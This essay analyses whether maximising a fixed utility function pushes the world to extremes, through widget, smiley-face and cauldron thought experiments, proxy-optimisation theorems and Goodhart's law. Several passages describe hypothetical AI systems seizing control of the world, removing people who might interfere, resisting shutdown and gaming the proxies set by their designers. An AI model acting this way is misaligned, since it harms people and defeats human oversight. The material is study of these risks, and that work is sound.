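# Does strong optimisation of a fixed utility function lead to extreme outcomes, and should we therefore expect utopia or dystopia?

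## The claim and the steps it depends on

According to a common argument in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people want, a powerful system that maximises one fixed goal will push the world to an extreme. The future would then be either wonderful or terrible, and rarely anything in between. The argument combines a mathematical observation, a judgement about value and a forecast about technology, and some of these could be right even if others are wrong.

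*Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, gives a simple example of a system whose sole goal is to make widgets. Building widgets the conventional way yields 10, building them efficiently yields 15, and inventing new ways to build them yields 30. Dominating the world's widget industry yields 10,000, and taking over the world and turning the universe to widget production yields 10⁶⁰. If more widgets are always better and nothing else counts, taking over the world beats the next best policy by a factor of 10⁵⁶. The people who set the goal presumably had an efficient factory in mind, but the goal gives no weight to anything the takeover would destroy.

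### Terms

An optimiser is a process that searches among options and picks those that score highest on some measure. A piece of software can be an optimiser, and so can a farmer who breeds only from the cows that give the most milk. A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for more preferred outcomes. It is fixed if it never changes. In the widget example, the utility function is the number of widgets.

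True utility measures how good an outcome is by what people actually care about. Nobody has managed to write down how to calculate true utility, so anyone who builds an optimiser has to have it optimise a proxy instead. For example, widget output is a decent proxy for a factory owner's interests while output stays between 10 and 30.

Optimisation pressure is how strongly the search selects among options, for example how many it compares before settling on one. Bits are a convenient unit. If only one in a million random options would score as well as the one the search found, the search applied about 20 bits of pressure, since 2²⁰ is roughly a million.

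An extreme state is a world in which some measurable quantities lie at or near the limit of what is possible. This is different from extreme value, which a world has when it is extremely good or extremely bad by true utility. A physicist could establish that a universe full of widgets is in an extreme state, but judging how bad it is also requires a view about what matters.

### Where the idea comes from

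Writers on the subject most often quote a sentence by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In *Of myths and moonshine*, a comment on Edge.org, Russell (2014) wrote that a system optimising a function of n variables, when its objective depends on only k of them, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, he added, the solution may be highly undesirable. He likened this to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

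For example, a factory's objective might count widgets and give no weight to the cleanliness of the river. If dumping waste saves a little money, and that money buys steel for one more widget, then the highest-scoring plan dumps all the waste. The plan pollutes the river because dumping increases output, and the system need not be hostile to rivers. A variable with no effect on widget production would not be pushed in either direction, which is one good reason for Russell to say "often".

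Eliezer Yudkowsky named this tendency and gave examples of it in *Edge instantiation*, an encyclopedia-style entry last edited in 2016. One example responds to a proposal by Bill Hibbard, an early writer on the problem, to give AI systems the goal of making humans smile, which a system could learn from pictures of smiling people. Yudkowsky replied that the highest-scoring plan would fill the reachable universe with molecular smiley faces, because making each smile as small as possible maximises their number. The problem comes partly from ambiguity in the word "smile" and partly from the optimisation itself. A system that picked at random among all the things that resemble smiles might occasionally produce something odd, but a system that picks the top scorer will tend to do so every time.

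Yudkowsky's companion entry, *Unforeseen maximum*, describes the same failure from the designer's side. It distinguishes the goal given to the system, U, from the designer's own criterion of goodness, V. The designer considers the options that come to mind, sees that the one with the highest U also scores well on V, and concludes that a system maximising U will do good. But the system searches a larger set of options, which may contain one with a higher U and a far lower V.

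He illustrates this with a 2009 talk in which the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that an AI should maximise its gain in compressing sensory data over time. Schmidhuber expected this goal to motivate science and art, since both involve finding patterns. Yudkowsky suggested that the system could score more easily by building a device that encrypts a highly regular stream of ones and zeros and then reveals the key. The stream looks like noise and can't be compressed until the key arrives, when it compresses to almost nothing. The device can repeat this indefinitely. These are all thought experiments. They show that a goal can have a maximum its designer overlooked, but not how often real systems find one.

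### The argument in four steps

Russell writes only that a solution "may be" undesirable. Yudkowsky's entries support a forecast of disaster if people build advanced AI with present attitudes, but not a forecast of two opposite outcomes. A critic's essay, *Why I do not have a strongly bimodal prediction*, states the two-sided conclusion more plainly. It describes a story common on the forum LessWrong: if people solve the alignment problem and apply the solution before an incredibly powerful AI arrives, the result is roughly utopia, and otherwise everyone dies. This gives a probability distribution over how much of the future's possible value is realised, with one peak near 0% and another near 100%. The critic calls the story an extreme simplification and doesn't attribute it to any particular thinker.

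To get from Russell's observation to those two peaks, one needs something like the following.

1. Strong optimisation produces an extreme state.
2. An extreme state has extreme value.
3. An optimiser of one fixed utility function will steer the future.
4. So we should expect utopia or dystopia.

Each step can fail while the others hold.

Strong optimisation might not produce an extreme state if the goal is modest. Suppose that the widget system has to make exactly 15 widgets. Efficient production achieves that, and world domination looks pointless. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* raises this objection and then answers it. Let the utility be −(w − 15)², where w is the number of widgets, so that any deviation from 15 costs something. In a world with random disturbances the expected utility of a policy is

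−Var(w) − (E[w] − 15)²

The second term is zero when average output is 15, which an ordinary factory can manage. The first term, the variance of output, keeps falling as the system gains control over whatever might disturb production. The system can lower it by adding spare capacity, controlling the supply chain or removing people who might interfere. Even with a modest output target, the system is therefore optimising for extremely low variance.

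Yudkowsky makes the same point with a cauldron. In *Edge instantiation*, a system scores 1 if the cauldron holds at least four buckets of water and 0 otherwise. It can still raise the probability of success from 99.9% to 99.99% by building extra agents that keep refilling the cauldron. This adds only 0.0009 to the expected score, so a penalty of 0.001 for the extra agents would reverse the choice. Yudkowsky argues that after such repairs the maximum tends to move to another edge. If the system is forbidden to move more than 50 kilograms of material, it stays within the limit by building small machines that build further machines and flood the room anyway. He presents the claim that every simple repair fails in this way as a hypothesis.

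Whether optimisation leads to extreme outcomes depends a good deal on how wide a range of options the system searches. A controller with five settings cannot cause a flood, whatever its utility function. The page *If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what's the problem?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, argues that a superintelligence would have so many new options that practically every choice it made would be extreme by today's standards. The page also makes a stronger general claim than Russell did. According to the page, a theorem guarantees solutions at the extremes for one class of simple problems, and such solutions are usual well beyond that class.

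An extreme state need not have extreme value. Public health campaigns cut the number of people who catch smallpox each year to zero, the lowest it can go, and it has stayed there since the end of the 1970s. This made the world better but did not make it a utopia. In Russell's sentence, the solution is undesirable only if one of the neglected variables is something people care about. Political power is a harder case. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an article on how to improve the long-term future, describes a hypothetical dictator in permanent control of the whole world. The resulting society could be anywhere from maximally bad to maximally good, depending on what the dictator wants. A ruler who spent most of the world's wealth on temples and left everyone else in modest comfort would create a very strange world of middling value.

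The third step could fail because no single optimiser ever steers the future, or because the systems that do steer it lack fixed utility functions. The critic of the two-peaked forecast mainly disputes this step, expecting a compromise among many stakeholders, much as now. The critic also expects weaker AI systems to change the world gradually before any system could disempower humanity. On this view, AI abilities would be uneven, so a system that is superhuman at mathematics might be ordinary at other things, and people would find AI systems easier to trade with than the standard story assumes. The critic lists these expectations quickly, with little argument for each, but they concern a premise that Russell's observation does nothing to support.

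Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not quite follow, because they don't establish how likely each outcome is. If nearly every proxy leads to a worthless world under strong optimisation, we should mostly expect the worst outcomes, and if designers can reliably specify what people care about, we should mostly expect the best ones. A forecast with peaks at both extremes is reasonable only if we are really unsure which of these situations we are in.

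### Two kinds of dystopia

"Dystopia" is also ambiguous, since it covers both a future with no value and a future with negative value. The essay *Varieties of doom* makes a similar complaint about "doom", which people apply to AI outcomes both milder and worse than death.

*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) values futures on a scale with zero at extinction, and uses gambles to compare them. One future is more than twice as good as another if a 50% chance of the first and a 50% chance of near-term extinction is better than the second for certain. A near-best future has at least 90% of the value of a future at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. Near-zero futures are worth about as much as an empty universe, and strongly negative futures are worse than that, for instance because they contain suffering on a vast scale.

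A future of near-zero value could still contain humans, and they could be happy. *Beyond Existential Risk* includes the case of a misaligned superintelligence that takes control and creates a future of almost no value, yet conserves *Homo sapiens* the way people conserve giant pandas. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that a civilisation flourishing across a whole galaxy could have billions of times the value of one that never left the solar system. On a moral view that adds up wellbeing across everyone who ever lives, a small and happy civilisation could therefore have close to zero value compared with what was possible, although few of its citizens would call it a dystopia.

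Strongly negative futures probably need a different cause. A system that turns everything into widgets or paperclips destroys what people value because its goal gives those things no weight. It has no reason to create suffering for its own sake, though it might create some as a by-product. In *Hyperexistential separation* (2017), Yudkowsky considered outcomes worse than quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. He observed that a system optimising an exact representation of true utility, V, is close in design to one optimising −V. An error as small as a reversed sign could then turn the best outcome into the worst, so he recommended designs far from any system that optimises −V. Kaj Sotala and Lukas Gloor went further in a paper from the same year, arguing that astronomical suffering is a risk comparable to extinction in severity and probability. No past cases support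 either claim, and the one about probability is much harder to defend.

Whether the bad outcome is near zero or negative changes what a reasonable person would choose. If a near-best future has value 1, an even gamble between it and a near-zero future is worth about 0.5, which beats a guaranteed middling future worth 0.3. If the bad outcome is −1 instead, the gamble is worth 0, and the middling future is better. The distinction also changes what "extreme value" can mean in the second step. On a scale from strongly negative to near-best, a universe of paperclips falls somewhere in the middle, and is extreme only compared with the better future that could have happened.

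Different parts of the argument call for different kinds of evidence. Mathematical proofs bear on whether strong optimisation ends in an extreme state. Statistics and controlled experiments can show what happens to true utility as optimisation pressure on a proxy grows, if researchers can measure both. Observation of deployed AI bears on whether real systems pursue one fixed goal. Selective breeding, numerical targets and companies are older cases of hard selection, though they involve far weaker optimisers than those the argument is about. The value of an extreme world is largely a philosophical question. Expert surveys record what informed people expect of the conclusion, but do not test any premise.

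## When maximising ends at the edge of what is possible

Whether a maximum lies at an edge depends on how utility grows with each quantity and how the available resources limit those quantities. The best choice may be a corner solution, where everything goes to one use and some other quantity falls to its limit, often zero, or a balance that includes some of everything.

### A budget of 100

Suppose an optimiser divides a budget of 100 between x and y, where each costs 1 per unit and neither can go below zero. If utility is 2x + y, every unit of budget moved from y to x raises utility by 1, so the optimiser spends all 100 on x. It does the same even if x is worth only slightly more than y, as in 1.01x + y.

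Now let utility be 2 ln x + ln y, where ln is the natural logarithm. A logarithm has diminishing returns, because each doubling raises it by the same amount, so going from 1 to 2 adds as much as going from 50 to 100. One more unit of x adds about 2/x to utility, and one more of y adds about 1/y. At the maximum these are equal, since otherwise moving some of the budget from one to the other would raise utility. So x is twice y however large the budget is, and here the split is 66.7 to 33.3.

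If the utility function is ln x alone, returns to x still diminish, but a unit of y now adds nothing. Even the hundredth unit of x adds a little, so the whole budget goes to x. Diminishing returns therefore protect a quantity only if it is in the function.

| Utility function | Split of 100 (x, y) | Split of 1,000,000 (x, y) |
|---|---|---|
| 2x + y | 100, 0 | 1,000,000, 0 |
| 2 ln x + ln y | 66.7, 33.3 | 666,667, 333,333 |
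| ln x | 100, 0 | 1,000,000, 0 |
| x² + y² | all to either one | all to either one |

The function in the last row has increasing returns. Splitting 100 evenly gives x² + y² = 5,000, while putting all 100 into one quantity gives 10,000. A function can therefore include both quantities, weight them equally and still have its maximum at a corner.

Some kinds of diminishing returns give weaker protection than the logarithm. With 10 ln(1 + x) + ln(1 + y), y adds utility at a rate of at most 1, and the optimiser buys none of it until its budget passes 9. Above that it buys some of both. The corner therefore appears only when resources are scarce, which is the opposite of what the argument about powerful optimisers would suggest.

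The example also shows that some mistakes in a proxy do much more harm than others. Suppose people value x and y equally, so true utility is ln x + ln y, but the optimiser maximises 2 ln x + ln y. Its split of 66.7 to 33.3 is as good for people as an even split of a budget of 94.3, so getting the weights wrong by a factor of two is equivalent to losing less than 6% of the budget. If the optimiser maximises ln x instead, y goes to zero and true utility falls without limit. The same happens with 1.01x + y, even though it includes both quantities and has nearly the right weights.

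Optimisation leads to corners most clearly in linear programmes, where both the utility function and the limits are linear. If a linear budget or diet problem has a best solution, at least one best solution lies at a corner. George Dantzig's *The Diet Problem* (1990) describes the first large test, in 1947, of the standard method he invented for solving linear programmes. The test was to find the cheapest adequate diet, a problem with 9 equations in 77 unknowns. The answer cost $39.69 a year at 1939 prices. A corner of this problem has at most nine non-zero amounts, so at least 68 of the 77 were zero.

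In the early 1950s Dantzig used the method to plan his own weight-loss diet. He limited himself to 1,500 calories a day and had the computer choose from over 500 foods to maximise how full he would feel, measured as the weight of the food minus its water content. The first menu was plausible except that it included 500 gallons of vinegar, which his data source had listed as containing no water. He removed vinegar, and the next menu included 200 bouillon cubes a day. His doctor explained that the nutritional requirements set no upper limit on salt because most people have enough sense not to eat too much of it. Dantzig capped the cubes at three. The following menu had two pounds of bran, and when he capped the bran, the computer replaced it with two pounds of molasses. His wife then put him on her own diet, which borrowed some good ideas from the menus, and he lost 22 pounds.

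This was a real optimiser, and each repair led to another extreme, much as Yudkowsky's hypothesis about patches would predict. But Dantzig's measure of fullness was linear, so the second pound of bran counted as much as the first, and some corner of the set of possible diets was bound to be optimal. A measure that levelled off might have given him a mixed diet. The extreme menus did no harm, because somebody checked each one before cooking it.

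### What happens to the things a proxy leaves out

Russell's remark about neglected variables was informal, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) proved a similar result in a model they built for *Consequences of Misaligned AI*.

In the model, a human cares about L attributes of the world, and true utility U increases with each of them. The human acts through a robot that maximises a proxy, which increases with each of J attributes and ignores the rest, where J is smaller than L. Each attribute has a minimum level. A world is feasible only if C(s) is at most zero, where s lists the levels of all L attributes and the cost function C increases with each of them. All the attributes therefore draw on the same limited resources. The robot improves the proxy bit by bit and, given unlimited time, gets as close as possible to the highest feasible proxy score.

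The first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its floor. Suppose an omitted attribute were still above its floor. The robot could lower it slightly without changing the proxy, then spend the freed resources on an attribute that the proxy counts. The proxy would rise, so the world had not yet reached the maximum. This holds however fast the returns diminish, as with ln x in the budget example.

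Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are costly to measure, and wellbeing is extremely hard to measure. The designers put only revenue and engagement into the proxy.

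Suppose the site starts with revenue and engagement at 1 each, and diversity and wellbeing at 7 each. This uses up the whole allowance, since 1 + 1 + 49 + 49 = 100, and true utility is 16. If the robot shifts resources evenly, true utility rises to its maximum of 20 when all four attributes are at 5. But the proxy can still go higher, so the robot continues until revenue and engagement are at about 7.1 each and the other two are at zero. True utility is then about 14.1, lower than at the start.

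The site has reached an extreme state, but it has lost only about 12% of its original value. The squares limit the damage, because pushing diversity below zero would use up the allowance again. (Strictly speaking, this breaks the model's rule that cost increases with every attribute, which holds here only above zero.)

The second theorem gives a condition for unlimited losses. For every level of true utility, however low, the set of worlds that are at least that good and within the resource limits, ignoring the floors, must be compact. Roughly, this means that going far enough in any direction leads to a world that either exceeds the resource limits or is worse than the chosen level. If the condition holds, maximising any proxy that leaves something out will take true utility below any given level, provided that the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. If it fails, the robot can maximise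 at least one incomplete proxy while true utility keeps returning to some fixed level.

*Against Proxy Optimization*, by the philosopher Sven Neth, illustrates the role of the floors with a two-attribute example. True utility is x + y, where x is happiness and y is beauty, and the limit is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. With floors at zero, the best world has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. A robot that maximises happiness alone ends with 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. If the floor for beauty is −100 instead, the robot reduces beauty all the way to −100, because every reduction allows slightly more happiness. It gives up 100 units of beauty to raise happiness by 0.07, from 4.25 to 4.32, and true utility falls to about −96.

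Whether neglecting an attribute causes a moderate loss or a disaster therefore depends on how bad that attribute can get. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems don't establish this limit for attributes in the real world.

### Which assumptions carry the result

The result depends mostly on the assumption that getting more of any attribute always requires giving something up. A referee for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, wrote that the paper's assumptions of strict increase were "doing a lot of work". The referee also restated the first theorem more plainly, saying that if moving in one direction always increases the utility available from moving in others, an optimal agent will move in that direction as far as it can.

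Put this way, the theorem is nearly obvious, and it is easier to see where it stops applying. Suppose a widget factory needs clean river water to cool its machines. Cleaner water then helps production up to a point, and a system that maximises only widget production will keep the river that clean. Many other things people value, such as healthy workers and honest suppliers, are also useful for other purposes in this way. But this protects the river only to the level of cleanliness the machines need, and only until someone finds a cheaper way to cool them.

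Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a sufficient condition for unlimited losses. They define the sensitivity of an attribute as the extra true utility from a little more of it, divided by the extra cost. Given low enough floors, the loss is unlimited if three things hold: each attribute's sensitivity falls towards zero as the attribute increases, utility and cost are each a sum of separate contributions from the attributes, and the marginal cost of each attribute never falls below some positive amount. The NeurIPS reviews also describe this additivity as an "incredibly strong assumption". It excludes cases where, say, wealth is worth more to healthy people, but the theorems about floors don't depend on it.

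Diminishing returns in the proxy keep its attributes in balance. Under the condition on sensitivity, diminishing returns in true utility also matter. They make neglect more harmful, because each further unit of revenue benefits people less while each further unit of lost wellbeing harms them more.

The theorems also assume that the robot has as long as it needs. Neth points out that they don't specify how fast the omitted attributes fall, and quotes Keynes's line that in the long run we are all dead. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) similarly qualifies the most drastic claim in this area, that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, would result in human extinction. The paper calls this the weak version of "Extinction-level Goodhart's Law". It treats this as a claim about the limit of extreme optimisation, separate from a forecast that extinction will happen or an estimate of how much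 optimisation it would take.

### Proxies that leave nothing out

A proxy that depends on everything people care about, which a designer might use to try to avoid the theorems, can still be wrong. Neth gives the example of someone who knows that true utility is a weighted sum of two features, doesn't know the weights, and uses the unweighted sum instead. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study this wider kind of error in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. They call a proxy catastrophic if maximising it ever harder lowers expected true utility to its lowest possible value, whichever optimisation method the agent uses.

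Their simplest model has a finite number of possible worlds, each with a true utility between 0 and 1. Training ensures that the agent's scores are wrong for at most a given fraction of worlds. If no world is perfect (has a true utility of exactly 1), a single wrong score is enough to allow a catastrophic proxy. People can tolerate more errors as the number of perfect worlds grows, because a catastrophic proxy has to misjudge every perfect world and at least one other.

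Cross and colleagues give the example of a railway junction with two trains and two switches. The four possible settings have true utilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last is a crash. The agent scores the first three settings correctly but gives the crash a score of 1. If the agent works like their example optimiser, it multiplies the initial probability of each outcome by e^(kg), where g is the agent's score for that outcome and k is its optimising power, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If all four settings are equally likely at first, the chance of a crash is 25% with k = 0, about 70% with k = 10 and about 99% with k = 50. Expected true utility falls from 0.5 to 0.26 and then to 0.006.

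These results concern whether a catastrophic proxy exists among those that would pass the test, not how likely training is to produce one. An error on one world in a billion does serious damage only if it puts a terrible world at the top of the agent's ranking, which most errors would not do. But if a terrible world is at the top, a strong optimiser will find it. Cross and colleagues also find a condition under which even a proxy that is sensitive to every attribute is catastrophic.

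### When maximising a proxy does harm

Neth observes that the first theorem shows only that the omitted features fall to their minimum values. To conclude that maximising a proxy is bad, one must also show that this outcome is bad. Compactness was supposed to supply that step, but he argues that it is both too weak and too strong.

Compactness is too weak a condition to guarantee harm, because the floors can prevent it. In the happiness and beauty example, compactness holds when the floors are at zero. But if the world starts with 2 of each, a robot that maximises happiness alone raises true utility from 4 to 4.25, even though it eliminates all beauty.

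The compactness assumption is too strong because it excludes any utility function with a limit on how bad things can get. If nothing can be worse than some level, then the set of feasible worlds at least that good includes every feasible world, however far away, so it isn't compact. But proxies can presumably do harm even if there is a worst possible world.

Neth replaces compactness with two conditions. Minimal Balance holds if, in every feasible world with the highest true utility, at least one omitted feature is above its floor. Maximising the proxy then can't produce the best world. Actual Balance holds if some omitted feature is above its floor today, and every feasible world with that feature at its floor is worse than the present one. Maximising the proxy then eventually makes things worse than they are now. His example is a university department that maximises the number of papers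 it publishes. It could perhaps accept slightly less significant papers in exchange for many more of them, but no number of papers would make up for a complete lack of significance.

Neth's Actual Balance condition is plausible for many things people value. It requires only a judgement about which worlds are worse than today's, so it doesn't depend on whether a fixed list of numbers mapped to a single value can capture human preferences, which a NeurIPS referee had doubted.

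It also establishes less than the argument for extreme outcomes needs, since a world only 1% worse than today's would satisfy it. Neth measures the harm against both the best feasible world and the present one. In the happiness and beauty example, the final world is 2.4 worse than the best feasible world and, if the world starts with 3 of each, 1.75 worse than the present one. Neth also considers an S-shaped version of true utility, 1/(1 + e^−(x + y)), which always lies between 0 and 1. The best feasible world then scores 0.999 and the corner scores 0.986, so maximising happiness alone takes the world to an edge but leaves it almost as good as the best feasible world.

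### Remedies that work in the model

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that some changes to the model prevent the loss. The simplest is to make the robot hold every omitted attribute constant. If the proxy is true utility with those attributes fixed at their present levels, any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true utility. They admit that this is hard, because there are presumably many omitted attributes, many of them unknown. One NeurIPS referee objected that holding them constant might not be desirable. If a tree is growing and its height isn't in the proxy, the robot has to keep cutting the tree to hold its height constant.

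They also let the human replace the proxy, or switch the robot off, at regular intervals. In the worst case this doesn't help, because the robot could destroy much of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain before the human reacts, and the safest choice would be to switch it off immediately. So they also assume that the robot is efficient, meaning that it lowers an omitted attribute only where doing so benefits the proxy. The human should then put the J attributes with the highest sensitivity into the proxy. For small enough changes, any efficient increase in the proxy then also increases true utility.

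The recommendation site shows why. An attribute at level s has a sensitivity of 1/(2s). This is initially 0.5 for revenue and engagement and 0.07 for diversity and wellbeing, so the designers chose the right proxy. When all four attributes reach 5, their sensitivities are equal at 0.1, and the proxy is wrong from then on. A human who checked often enough would stop the robot at that point. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that if the human always chooses the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the robot holds all the others constant, the world converges to the best feasible state.

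But calculating sensitivities requires knowing the true utility function and the cost function. As a referee noted, a human who had the true utility function could just give it to the robot. Neth makes the same objection and proposes a weaker rule he calls chill optimisation, which is to maximise the best available proxy and stop when things start getting worse. This requires only a sense of whether life is improving, though even that can mislead, because harm may appear late or have some other cause. An AI system might also resist being switched off.

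All of these remedies except holding the omitted attributes constant require someone to change the goal or stop the search, so they help only if the utility function isn't really fixed.

### Why a modest goal may not be enough

Asking for less is another way to try to avoid extremes, but it can still leave an agent with a reason to keep optimising. The cauldron agent from *Edge instantiation*, whose score is capped at 1, has no use for extra water, but it still gains by raising its chance of success from 99.9% to 99.99%.

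This happens because expected utility is linear in probability, so an increase of 0.0009 counts for as much at the top of the scale as at the bottom. The cap on the score removes the incentive to add water without limit, but it leaves an incentive to become as certain as possible. This is the same as the 2x + y case, with probability in place of x. The agent will use anything missing from its utility function to gain extra certainty, because using it doesn't lower the agent's utility.

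The widget system that loses utility equal to the square of the difference between its output and 15 is a similar case. Stuart Armstrong used it to restate a point that Yudkowsky and others had already made. Suppose that an ordinary factory averages 15 widgets with a standard deviation of 2, which gives an expected utility of −4. Gaining enough control over suppliers, weather and people to reduce the standard deviation to 0.1 would raise expected utility to −0.01. Output would still average 15, but it would be abnormally steady. The same problem arises with any smooth function that peaks at 15, because it curves downwards on both sides of the peak and so penalises variation.

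A reasonable reply is that the incentive is small. The cauldron agent can gain at most 0.001 by becoming more certain, and the factory can gain at most 4, whereas a system that makes as many widgets as possible gains a factor of 10⁵⁶ by taking over the world. If a modest system's utility function penalises effort or disruption even slightly, the penalty will soon exceed the remaining gain. I think this reply succeeds for the penalties that designers remember to include, but the side effects they forget still carry no penalty.

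Designers could also replace the maximiser with a satisficer, which accepts any plan that is good enough, such as one with an expected utility of at least 0.999. Filling the cauldron and shutting down passes this test, but so does flooding the room. Yudkowsky argues that the result depends on how the agent comes up with plans. If an internal process picks whichever plan takes up the least disk space, for example, it might pick the flood. A satisficer might also reach 0.999 most easily by building a second agent that does maximise.

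Both are possibilities, and Yudkowsky does not estimate how common they would be. An agent that considered familiar plans first would fill the cauldron and stop. Still, his argument shows that limiting the final choice does not limit every earlier step. In 2016 he thought three approaches might work: a utility function that covers everything people value, an agent whose searches are limited at every stage, and an agent that avoids large effects of any kind. He knew of no formula for the last one.

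He also warns that an agent's good behaviour in a narrow test is weak evidence of how it will behave in a wider setting. An agent with few options may have only ordinary ways to raise its score, and so appear to work as intended. With the same utility function, it may choose something extreme once it can search more widely.

### Would uncertainty make an optimiser cautious?

The models so far assume that the optimiser knows what its actions will do. *AGI is likely to be cautious*, a post about artificial general intelligence on an AI discussion forum, rejects Russell's claim because it relies on this assumption. Its author imagines a very intelligent paperclip maximiser that could use the whole solar system for its plan. But there might be physics it hasn't discovered, or a distant rival that would notice the power output and destroy it. The author expects such a system to learn first, to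 avoid steps that it can't undo, and to make paperclips only with resources it can spare.

A pure maximiser has reason to delay an irreversible plan when waiting could reveal something important, even if it has no concern for people. Suppose the plan is worth 100, but there is a 5% chance that some unknown fact makes it worthless and a different plan worth 100 instead. Acting now is worth 95 on average. If waiting reveals the fact but lowers the value of either plan by 1, waiting is worth 99, so the maximiser waits.

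The author adds in the comments that textbook optimisation assumes one can try any value of the variables in any order, whereas in the real world, reaching some states permanently rules out others. The author suspects that extreme states do this more often than moderate ones, but admits that this part is "handwavy".

Several readers disagreed. One said that the post never considers whether the search for information would itself lead to extremes, and another argued that it could. A telescope better than anything humans have built might take a large share of Earth's resources, and the system would try to make sure that nobody could shut it down in the meantime. This reader added that complete control of the Earth isn't extreme by cosmic standards, and that a strong enough AI could achieve it without killing anyone and decide later whether to kill people. A third reader expected a more reckless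 AI to overpower the cautious ones.

The post already accepts much of this. It doesn't claim that caution makes human survival more likely, since a system could store people's DNA in case it needed them later. It also predicts that the paperclips will come eventually, and that weaker systems may not be cautious at first. So caution mainly affects the timing. A cautious system preserves whatever might still prove useful for making paperclips, but only while it is uncertain.

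Uncertainty can also give an optimiser a reason to seek control. A system aiming for exactly 15 widgets gains from controlling its suppliers only if random disturbances could affect the factory. An optimiser in an unpredictable world therefore has reason both to delay irreversible steps and to bring its surroundings under control. Which matters more depends on how much the optimiser must give up to gain control and how much of that control it can undo.

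## Selecting hard on an imperfect measure

An exam that covers the whole syllabus can still give some students more marks than their knowledge deserves. A college that admits only the very top scorers will admit many of those students. When we select hard on a proxy like this, the effect on true utility depends on how large the errors can get and which options they favour.

The general worry is called Goodhart's law. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart said that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its best-known wording, that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

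### Four ways for a measure to fail

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms.

- Regressional: choosing the highest proxy scores also chooses the errors that inflated them. A coach who drafts basketball players by height alone gets a weaker team than the general link between height and skill would suggest.
- Extremal: selection reaches unusual cases where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. A gauge that measures wind speed well in ordinary weather may read too low in a storm beyond its design limit.
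- Causal: someone changes the proxy in a way that doesn't change the goal. People carry umbrellas when it rains, but carrying one won't bring rain.
- Adversarial: other agents exploit the measure for purposes of their own. British officials in colonial India supposedly paid a reward for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to collect it.

The height and umbrella examples come from Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of unsolved problems in the theory of agents. They suggest that as optimisation pressure increases, the regressional mechanism tends to appear first, then the causal, the extremal and the adversarial. If so, a proxy that has held up under mild pressure has mostly been tested against only the first mechanism. They add that the adversarial kind doesn't need a human opponent, because a search through enough options will include some that amount to strategies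 for fooling whoever set the measure.

### The best of a million

The regressional mechanism is the easiest to calculate. Suppose each option has a goal score, which stands for true utility, and a proxy score, which equals the goal score plus an error. The goal score and the error are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An optimiser looks at some number of random options and picks the one with the highest proxy score.

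The proxy is the sum of the goal and an independent error, each with variance 1, so its variance is 2 and its standard deviation is about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, which gives a proxy score of about 3.5. The goal and the error have the same distribution, so on average each makes up half of that score.

| Options compared | Pressure in bits | Proxy score of the winner | Its goal score | Goal score with a perfect measure |
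|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.6 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 13.3 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 19.9 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

As the optimiser searches harder, the goal score keeps rising, but only half as fast as the proxy. Anyone who takes the proxy at face value will therefore be increasingly disappointed. The goal score stays at about 71% of what selecting on a perfect measure would have achieved, however many options there are.

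A noisier proxy lowers the goal's share of the winning score without changing the pattern. In general, that share equals the goal's variance divided by the total variance. If the error's standard deviation is 2 instead of 1, the share is one fifth, and the option with the highest proxy score out of a million has an average goal score of 2.2.

Demski and Garrabrant point out that a statistician can remove the disappointment by using a Bayes estimate, which combines the proxy score with what is known about typical goal scores. In the table's example, this means halving every proxy score. The predictions are then right on average, but the order of the options does not change, so the optimiser still picks the same one.

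Sometimes the correction improves the choice. Suppose the goal is standard normal as before and the error is +10 or −10 with equal probability. A proxy score of 11 then almost certainly means a goal of 1, and a score of −8 almost certainly means a goal of 2, so the second option is better despite its far lower score. With 100 options, choosing by the corrected score raises the average goal from about 2.2 to 2.5. But making the correction requires knowing how the errors are distributed.

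### When a few errors are enormous

Under a bell curve, very large errors are so rare that they hardly matter. A heavy-tailed distribution has many more of them. Formally, the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than every decaying exponential, such as e^(−x) or e^(−x/100), as x grows. City sizes and personal fortunes, for example, have heavy tails.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that heavy-tailed errors in a proxy can cancel the whole benefit of selecting on it. If the error is independent of the goal score and has a sufficiently heavier tail than the goal score, then as the threshold for selection on the proxy rises without limit, the average goal score of the options above it approaches the average over all options.

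In a numerical example of this, the goal is still standard normal, but the error exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for every x above 1. One error in a thousand is larger than 10, and one in a million is larger than 100. (The error is never below 1, but adding a constant to every score doesn't change which option scores highest.) The next table gives the average goal score among the options with the highest proxy scores. Taking a random option from the top 1% is much like taking the best of 100.

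| Share of options kept | Average goal, normal error | Average goal, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Top 1% | 1.9 | 0.75 |
| Top 0.1% | 2.4 | 0.3 |
| Top one in a million | 3.5 | 0.03 |

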